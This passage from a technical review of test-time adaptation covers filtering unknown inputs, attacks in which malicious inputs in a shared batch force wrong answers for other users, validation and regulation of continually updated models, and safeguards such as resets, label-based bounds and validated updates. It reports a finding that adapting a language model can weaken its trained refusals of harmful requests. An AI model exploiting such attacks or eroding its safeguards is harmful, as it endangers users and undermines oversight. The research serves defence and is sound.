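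In another test, unknown pictures arrived in separate batches from known ones. This made almost no difference to OSTTA or UniEnt when the overall share of unknown pictures was the same. OSTTA's accuracy was 35.1% with three unknown batches for every known one, and 35.0% when three quarters of each batch was unknown. The loss on unknown pictures fell during the first stretch of unknown batches, which means the model was growing more confident about pictures for which it had no correct category.

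Filtering out unknown inputs before an update helps only if the filter detects them. In the test with house numbers, SAR's entropy filter rejected 9% of the unknown pictures and UniEnt's filter rejected 77%. COME may also help. When half the inputs were outliers, adding it to Tent lowered the false positive rate from 68.3% to 61.6%, below the frozen model's 66.3%.

### How one party's inputs affect another's answers

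A frozen model usually processes each input independently, so one user's picture can't affect another user's result. Adaptation can remove this protection in two ways. First, the whole batch shares normalisation statistics. If a channel has the value 2 for nine pictures and 12 for a tenth, the tenth raises the mean from 2 to 3, and the layer subtracts 3 from all ten. Second, the updated parameters can let one batch affect the results of users who arrive later. An unusual input can have these effects by accident, and an attacker can try to cause them deliberately.

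In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) measured the risk under assumptions that favour the attacker, who knows the model's current parameters and can see everyone else's inputs. On ImageNet-C, when malicious inputs made up 5% of a batch, the attacker could force a chosen wrong answer for someone else's image in more than 92% of trials with each of the six methods tested. When malicious inputs made up 10%, Tent's average error on the other images rose from 45% to 75%.

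Few outsiders would know that much. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, assumed that an attacker knows only the model as originally released and the results of the attacker's own queries, and that the attacker's inputs arrive among those of ordinary users. The table gives the error on ordinary users' images without malicious inputs and with the most harmful kind tested, spread evenly through the stream.

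| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.8% | 82.1% |
| Tent | 19.7% → 73.9% | 63.5% → 78.0% |
| EATA | 18.0% → 45.2% | – |
| SAR | 18.9% → 26.8% | 61.3% → 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% → 18.3% | 63.0% → 68.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% → 19.1% | 53.4% → 59.9% |

Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than earlier work suggested. The table supports this for CoTTA and ROID, which both limit the effect of any single update by averaging weights, but not for Tent, which ended up far worse than the frozen model on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C, every adapted model still made fewer errors than the frozen one.

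These figures are averages over all ordinary users, so they could hide serious harm to one targeted person's input. Resistance to hostile inputs also doesn't guarantee long-term stability. CoTTA's averaged teacher deteriorated on the long streams described earlier, which contained no hostile data.

Known defences reduce the risk but don't remove it. Wu and colleagues used models trained to resist hostile inputs and gave the original training statistics more weight in the normalisation. This lowered the attack success rate by about 40 to 50 points with little loss of ordinary accuracy, but attacks using more hostile inputs could still succeed. Su and colleagues found promise in confidence filters, altered copies of each input, averaged weights and random restoration of the original parameters. A confidence filter alone is not enough, since EATA has one and its error still more than doubled.

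Adapting to each input separately and then restoring the original parameters, as MEMO does, closes both routes.

*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) finds that adapting a language model, even on an ordinary prompt, can weaken its trained refusals of harmful requests. The effect was smallest in the largest models tested.

### Validating a model that keeps changing

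Before release, a developer measures a model's error on a labelled test set. The result applies to the parameters tested, so once an update changes them, the developer needs further evidence that the result still holds.

How much evidence testing before deployment provides depends on what the method carries over from one input to the next. If it restores the original parameters after every input, the whole procedure stays the same throughout deployment, so the developer can validate it much like a frozen model, as long as adaptation is switched on during the test. If the method adapts to a batch and then resets, each answer also depends on the other inputs in that batch, so the test batches need a realistic size and mixture of inputs.

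If updates accumulate, an answer can depend on every input the model has received since release, so two hospitals that install the same approved tumour classifier may soon be running different versions of it. One version may label every slide "normal", as happened in one of Nielen and colleagues' tests. The alarm used to detect errors also needs validation, because a threshold chosen at release may catch fewer of them after a week of updates.

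The developer then has to test whole streams, which takes far more data. Suppose 20 independent streams of 10,000 images each show no collapse. That test uses 200,000 images but provides only 20 observations of whether a stream collapses. If the true collapse rate were 14%, a test of 20 streams would still find no collapses about 5% of the time. The test also provides no direct evidence about streams longer than 10,000 images. For a robot or a car, the developer would need closed-loop tests as well.

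Rules for medical devices deal with changing models mainly by requiring manufacturers to plan the changes in advance. In the United States, a 2022 law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The guidance also covers changes that software makes automatically.

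Continual test-time adaptation fits this approach poorly. A manufacturer that retrains a tumour detector twice a year can test each version on labelled slides before hospitals receive it. Tent changes the parameters after every batch, when there are no labels to test the result. A plan could specify the update rule, the parameters it may change and how far they may move. The manufacturer would still need evidence that the models within those limits are safe, but it couldn't test them all.

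The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented for the initial assessment don't count as one. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, providers must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. A test on a fixed set of images can't show whether they have done so.

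## Safeguards for updating a model inside a loop

An operator can limit the harm from updates by choosing when to try them, testing each one before it controls anything, using information from outside the model, and restoring an earlier state if something goes wrong. Researchers have tested many of these safeguards only on stored data, and some become weaker when the model's own actions determine which data it receives.

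### Should an update be tried?

An operator could stop adapting when accuracy falls, but measuring accuracy requires labels. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) estimates accuracy without them. The adapted model predicts each batch once as usual and ten more times with dropout, which sets a random subset of the network's internal values to zero. The share of dropout predictions that differ from the usual ones is a first estimate of the error rate, and it is accurate if the model is well calibrated.

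A collapsed model gives nearly the same answer whatever is switched off, so this estimate would make it look almost perfect. AETTA therefore multiplies the share D of changed predictions by a correction:

error ≈ D × (E / E_max)⁻³

E is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch, and E_max is its highest possible value. If E is half of E_max, the multiplier is 8, and a disagreement of 5% becomes an estimated error of 40%. But if dropout changed no predictions, D would be zero, and the estimated error would be zero whatever the multiplier.

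On a stream of 15 corruptions from CIFAR-100-C, AETTA's estimate of the model's accuracy was off by 5.7 points on average over six adaptation methods. Using the model's average confidence as the estimate gave an error of 40.7 points. AETTA was sometimes much less accurate, with an error of 19.2 points for SoTTA on ImageNet-C, for example.

Lee and colleagues then used the estimate to trigger resets. Their rule restores the original model if the last five estimates are lower than the five before them, or if one falls below 20%. The resets raised accuracy by 36.8 points for Tent, 48.6 for EATA and 1.6 for CoTTA. They lowered it by 5 to 6 points for SAR, RoTTA and SoTTA, because needless resets discarded useful adaptation. The average gain across the six methods was 11.7 points, but no single method's change was close to that.

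AETTA's correction assumes that a healthy model predicts a variety of categories. If a robot faces one wall for a minute, it produces a batch with a single category, and AETTA can't distinguish this from collapse.

A few correct labels give firmer grounds for deciding whether to use an updated model. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of predicting each batch, including using the unchanged model. Its method, PORTAL, fixes all the predictions before requesting any labels, so each label can be used to score every option. It stops requesting labels once the remaining ones couldn't change the choice.

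PACS is a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. When its images arrived grouped by category, one intervention, which combined new normalisation statistics with mirrored copies, lowered accuracy from 50.88% to 22.58%. PORTAL avoided this drop, reaching 51.28%, but gained almost nothing over leaving the model unchanged. On CIFAR-10-C, where the same intervention works well, PORTAL reached 79.26%, slightly less than the 79.65% from always intervening.

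More labels can also make the choice worse if they come from unrepresentative inputs. Let Δ be the true accuracy advantage of the better of two options, b the bias in the labelled sample, σ the spread of a single comparison, and m the number of labels. The probability of choosing the worse option is

Φ(−√m (Δ + b) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With Δ = 0.05, b = −0.08 and σ = 0.5, this probability is 62% after 25 labels and 88% after 400. A robot can easily produce such a bias, because it can only collect labels in the places where its current policy takes it.

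### Tying interventions to a bound on error

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, let the choice of intervention depend on an upper bound on recent error. Their controller labels n inputs, drawn at random from a recent window, and computes

U = R̂ + √( log(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n )

R̂ is the error rate on the labelled inputs, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. In the experiments, δ was 5% and the highest acceptable error was 20%. Each action has a cost in arbitrary units:

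- If U is at most 20%, the controller can do nothing, recalibrate the probabilities (0.2), take a few adaptation steps (1.0) or request more labels (0.05 each).
- If U is above 20%, it hands inputs to a fallback, such as a human reviewer (0.3), and schedules a return to an earlier model (1.5) or retraining (12).

It therefore adapts only while the existing model is demonstrably good enough, which is when adaptation is least needed.

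A low bound requires many labels. With 50 labels and no errors, the bound is still 34%. Getting it below 20% takes 173 error-free labels, or about 850 if the model gets 10% of them wrong. The controller also lowers δ at each time step to keep the overall probability of failure at 5%, so later checks need even more labels.

The table shows the number of time steps on which error exceeded 20%, followed by the total cost.

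| Stream | Always adapting | Controller without the bound | Controller with the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour slides from several hospitals | 3, cost 58.0 | 7, cost 18.7 | 0, cost 24.6 |
| DomainNet, pictures in five styles | 6, cost 64.0 | 11, cost 22.5 | 1, cost 29.8 |
| CIFAR pictures with artificial shifts | 4, cost 52.0 | 8, cost 16.8 | 0, cost 21.2 |

The bound prevented nearly all violations at less than half the cost of constant adaptation. But when the controller can hand inputs over, the violation count covers only the inputs it answered itself, and the main results don't include how many those were. The costs also look low, and may leave out some of the labels the bound relies on. At 0.05 per label, the 24.6 units for the stream of tumour slides would cover at most 492 labels.

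Labels arrived 50 steps late in these tests, so the guarantee also covered only a window that had ended 50 steps earlier. On a stored stream, this delay matters only if conditions have changed since then, but in a robot the update itself can change them. A robot's movement also often has no single correct label to check it against.

### Should it be deployed?

Ji and colleagues designed VANE so that a robot can compute an update without immediately acting on it. Like TTT-VLA, VANE changes only latent prompts. Its surrogate task is to predict the visual features of the camera image eight steps ahead, using the current image and the policy's actions. The image captured at that later step provides the target for the prediction.

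1. The robot acts with its current prompts.
2. VANE watches for a sudden change in which parts of the image the network attends to, as when the gripper touches an object. Such a change triggers an attempted update.
3. It copies the prompts and takes one gradient step on the copy. The old prompts stay in control.
4. As new images arrive, it compares the prediction losses of the old and new prompts four times, with the same inputs and the same random noise.
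5. If the new prompts pass the test, they replace the old ones. Otherwise VANE discards them.

Let R be the relative fall in prediction loss from the old prompts to the new ones. VANE accepts the update only if all three of these conditions hold:

- R_focus > 0. The average loss falls on the 32 parts of the image that received the most attention when VANE proposed the update.
- R_global ≥ 0. The average loss over the whole image doesn't rise.
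- R_focus is positive in more than half of the comparisons, which means at least three out of four.

Suppose the old prompts have a focused loss of 0.50 in all four comparisons, and the new ones have losses of 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.40. The average loss falls by 3.5%, but VANE rejects the update because the loss falls in only one comparison.

Ji and colleagues first showed that sharing a prompt between tasks can lower the success rate. In simulated tests with a WidowX arm, an earlier version of the policy succeeded in 64.1% of attempts without adaptation, 63.3% with one prompt adapted to all four tasks together, and 66.1% with a separate prompt adapted to each task. VANE therefore keeps a bank of eight prompts and mixes two of them according to the image and the instruction.

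The table gives success rates on the WidowX arm, averaged over four saved versions of the policy from different points in training.

| Prompts | Frozen | Adapted on stored attempts | Updated immediately | Updated after validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 67.5% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 69.0% |
| Bank of eight | 70.7% | 69.4% | 70.3% | 71.2% |

VANE's reported gain is 3.2 points, from 68.0% to 71.2%. The frozen bank accounts for 2.7 of those points, and validated updates add only 0.5.

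The validation step has a clearer effect with a single prompt. Success was 69.0% with validation and 67.3% when Ji and colleagues kept the same triggers but accepted every update. They give no confidence intervals for these differences, and the results on a second robot were mixed. For one version of the policy on that robot, validated updates lowered success from 72.3% to 71.7%.

Validation also reduced the number of gradient steps. With the single prompt, VANE took an average of 612 steps per evaluation, compared with 45,824 for immediate updating, although it needed 4,831 extra forward evaluations to compare the prompts. It accepted only 19.4% of its proposed updates.

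Keeping the old prompts in control prevents a new prompt from lowering its loss by steering the robot towards predictable views. But the validation images then come from the old policy's actions, so VANE measures only how well the new prompts predict the results of those actions. How the new prompts would change the robot's behaviour remains unseen until they take over. A new prompt could predict the result of the old grip more accurately and still produce a worse grip.

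Small errors could also accumulate, because each accepted prompt becomes the standard for the next comparison. Regularly comparing new prompts with the original ones would help detect this, but it would measure prediction rather than success. Measuring success requires letting the model act with the new prompts, for example in a simulator or under close supervision.

### Can outside information be added?

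Even a yes-or-no answer from a person contains information that the model can't produce on its own. *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2025) uses three such answers for every batch of 64 images. Its method, BiTTA, selects the three predictions with the lowest confidence under dropout, and a person marks each as correct or incorrect. A gradient step then raises the probability of the correct predictions and lowers that of the incorrect ones. For the other images, BiTTA reinforces a prediction only if it stays the same under dropout.

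On a stream of 15 corruptions from CIFAR-10-C, the frozen model was 57.2% accurate. Training on the human answers alone raised accuracy to 58.9%, reinforcing stable predictions alone raised it to 82.6%, and doing both raised it to 87.2%. The answers therefore helped most when they corrected a method that already worked reasonably well.

Feedback answers don't make an unstable method safe. Lee and colleagues gave Tent and EATA as many answers as BiTTA, but their accuracy on CIFAR-100-C still fell to 20.9% and 2.2%, compared with 33.2% for the frozen model. Collapses like these inflate BiTTA's average advantage of 13.3 points over other methods. The next-best method, SAR with the same kind of feedback, was 3.4 points behind BiTTA on CIFAR-10-C and 1.8 points behind on CIFAR-100-C.

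The human effort is modest. In an earlier experiment that Lee and colleagues cite, people took 11.7 seconds to choose among 50 categories and got 12.7% wrong, but took 1.6 seconds to make a yes-or-no comparison and got 0.8% wrong. At the faster speed, the answers for 10,000 images would take about 13 minutes. But Lee and colleagues simulated the answers from the correct labels, so their experiments had no response delay. In a car, even 1.6 seconds is too long to wait for someone to approve a steering command, and the driver may not know until later whether the command was right.

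A second model can check actions before they happen, unlike the judge in SOLO, which assesses an episode afterwards. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, add a safety inspector to a robot that handles objects on a table. A small network selects the relevant rules from a written list, then a language model plans the task as a series of simple steps. The inspector compares the plan with the scene and, if it finds a hazard, sends corrected rules to the planner. After three failed plans, the system calls for human help. In one demonstration, the revised plan had the robot move a nearby pair of scissors before picking up a roll of tape.

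The best of three inspectors, trained on other scenes, correctly passed or failed 97.7% of 390 test cases. When it caught an unsafe plan, its complete correction matched the expected one only 67.1% of the time.

Wu, Liu and colleagues also update the inspector during deployment, using corrections that a reviewer model has approved. They tested the whole system on five successive groups of ten scenes. People judged the final plans safe and complete in 30%, 40%, 20%, 20% and 50% of the scenes, but there are too few scenes and the results are too uneven to show a trend. The same language model, GPT-5.5, writes the plans and reviews the corrections, so it could miss the same hazard twice. An inspector trained on such a mistake could then approve later plans that contain the hazard. Freezing the inspector would avoid this risk but would also stop it from learning about new hazards.

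### Moving first to find out what has changed

A robot can also gather outside information by making a few test movements. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies*, study changes that a camera can't show before the robot moves, such as a stiffer controller, a delay or a heavy load on the arm. Their method, PEA, leaves the policy frozen and corrects its commands. It describes the movement Δx along each axis with a simple model:

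Δxₜ = k g aₜ₋δ + β

Here a is the command and k is the normal movement per unit of command. Before each task, PEA estimates the gain g, the delay δ and the drift β from 30 steps of movement. It moves along one axis at a time, two steps in one direction and two steps back.

These commands add up to zero, so any net movement comes from the drift. If the arm ends 0.6 cm too low after 30 steps, the drift is 0.02 cm per step. The timing of the response gives the delay, and its size gives the gain. With a gain of 1.6, PEA replaces a command of 0.8 with 0.5, and the arm moves as the policy intended.

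In simulation, PEA raised the success rate under changes in stiffness, load and delay from 61.0% to 89.7% for one policy and from 63.5% to 89.0% for another. Its test movement led to gain errors of 1.8%, compared with about 14% for a random movement of the same length.

The correction can do harm when its model is incomplete. A version that estimated only the gain lowered success from 61.0% to 38.0%. With a delay, it failed every attempt, although the uncorrected policy succeeded in at least 92%. The robot's late response overlapped with commands in the opposite direction, so the estimated gain could turn negative and reverse the robot's movements. Even the full model describes stiffness only approximately, and with a softer controller it lowered success on one set of tasks from 79% to 62%.

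On a real arm carrying an extra 200 grams, the policy succeeded in four of ten attempts without PEA and eight of ten with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. PEA also assumes that conditions stay constant during a task. Its advantage in a loop is that the policy doesn't influence the test movements, so a bad policy can't distort the data used to correct it.

### Can it be undone?

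An operator who has saved a copy of the old parameters can easily restore them. Periodic resets prevented most of the damage on long image benchmarks, where the model's earlier mistakes did not affect the next image.

A full reset has to include everything the method has accumulated. Many optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, which could push the next update in the same direction as the one the operator just discarded. VANE therefore restores the optimiser's state along with the prompts. Lamaakal and colleagues' controller restores the matching calibration too. An averaged teacher or a memory of recent inputs could also bring the problem back if left in place.

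A reset does not undo the effects of past actions. Suppose a faulty update makes a car travel at an angle of two degrees to its lane. At 20 metres per second, it moves about 2.1 metres sideways in three seconds. Restoring the original policy corrects the steering rule, but the car is now partly in another lane, where the original policy may have had little training. Relying on the original policy alone can therefore be a poor choice when the need for a reset is most obvious.

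Software agents can often separate reversible actions, such as writing a draft, from irreversible ones, such as sending a payment. An operator could let the adapted model write drafts freely but require a frozen model or a person to approve payments. In a car, a comparable safeguard would be a separate controller that can bring the vehicle to a safe stop from any state the adapted policy leaves it in.

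### Lessons from adaptive control

Control engineers have studied parameter updates in a feedback loop for decades. An adaptive controller adjusts its parameters while it controls a machine or process, usually based on the tracking error, which is the difference between the intended and actual movement.

One of the main ideas in adaptive control is persistent excitation, which means that the signals in the loop keep varying enough to reveal all the unknown parameters. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) reports that persistent excitation makes the parameters converge, and that it makes the system robust if it is strong enough relative to the disturbances. It also reports that without persistent excitation, the parameters may not reach their true values, and disturbances can then cause sudden, large tracking errors, known as bursting.

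For example, suppose an arm moves 1 cm per unit of command, and a loose cable pulls it a further 0.05 cm at each step. The controller starts with the correct gain of 1, but its model leaves out the cable, so it keeps adjusting the gain to fit the movements it measures. The table shows what happens when it is then set to move the arm 10 cm in one step.

| Commands while adapting | Estimated gain | Actual movement |
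|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 | 1.50 | 6.7 cm |
| Always 1 | 1.05 | 9.6 cm |
| Alternating between 1 and −1 | 1.00 | 10.05 cm |
| Always 0.1, with a dead zone of 0.06 cm | 1.00 | 10.05 cm |
| Always 0.1, with the gain limited to 0.8–1.2 | 1.20 | 8.4 cm |

In the first row, the controller predicts every small movement perfectly with the wrong gain. The error appears only when the controller has to make a large movement. That movement would also mostly correct the gain estimate, so an engineer who checked it afterwards might find nothing wrong. Alternating commands cancel the effect of the cable, for the same reason that PEA moves the arm forwards and back.

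The last two rows use standard remedies. A dead zone stops the updates while the error is small enough to come from a disturbance. Projection keeps the parameters within a fixed range. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) also describes normalising the update, which means scaling it down according to the size of the signals so that a large signal can't cause an extreme change.

These remedies became important after researchers found that controllers with stability proofs could fail in practice. In the best-known example, published in 1985, Rohrs and colleagues showed that adaptive controllers could become unstable when the plant had unmodelled dynamics, meaning behaviour that the designer's equations left out. Checking the proof more carefully doesn't prevent this, because the proof is correct for the plant that the equations describe.

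In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) later proved that projection keeps all signals bounded for a class of plants that includes Rohrs and colleagues' example. The result holds for any commanded movement, whereas many earlier answers to the example needed persistent excitation. But the proof covers only plants with a single main variable and certain kinds of unmodelled behaviour.

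### Which guarantees carry over

The usual proofs in adaptive control require some knowledge of the plant. In the textbook's ideal case, the designer knows the plant's delay and the maximum complexity of its equations. A policy that turns camera images into movements has no comparable description of its plant, which includes the robot, the objects around it, the lighting and sometimes other drivers. The policy may also have no single set of correct parameters to converge to.

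Test-time adaptation also often lacks a tracking error. An adaptive autopilot can compare the measured height with the intended one, but an entropy loss includes no intended result to compare against.

| Remedy | What the proof needs | Closest equivalent for a neural policy |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent excitation | A plant model whose parameters varied signals can reveal | Varied inputs, or a memory that keeps unusual ones |
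| Dead zone | A limit on the size of disturbances | A minimum improvement before accepting an update |
| Projection | A range of parameters that contains a suitable controller | A maximum distance from the original weights |

An operator can use every method in the last column, but none of them comes with the guarantees from control theory. VANE, for instance, sets its minimum improvement to zero, so a tiny gain caused by noise can count in favour of an update. A higher minimum would filter out more noise, but nobody knows how high it has to be.

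Some guarantees don't require a model of the plant. Restoring saved parameters brings back exactly the same policy, and Lamaakal and colleagues' bound holds for any network if the labels come from a random sample of the window. But neither guarantees that the robot's next movements will be safe, because proving that requires knowing how the plant responds to them.

PEA avoids part of this difficulty by adapting a small, explicit model and leaving the neural policy frozen. Liu, Xie and colleagues prove that their test movements are enough to determine the gain, delay and drift if there is no noise, the delay is at most three steps, and those quantities fully describe how the arm responds. The proof covers only the arm's response to commands, so PEA can carry out a bad plan more accurately but can't correct the plan.
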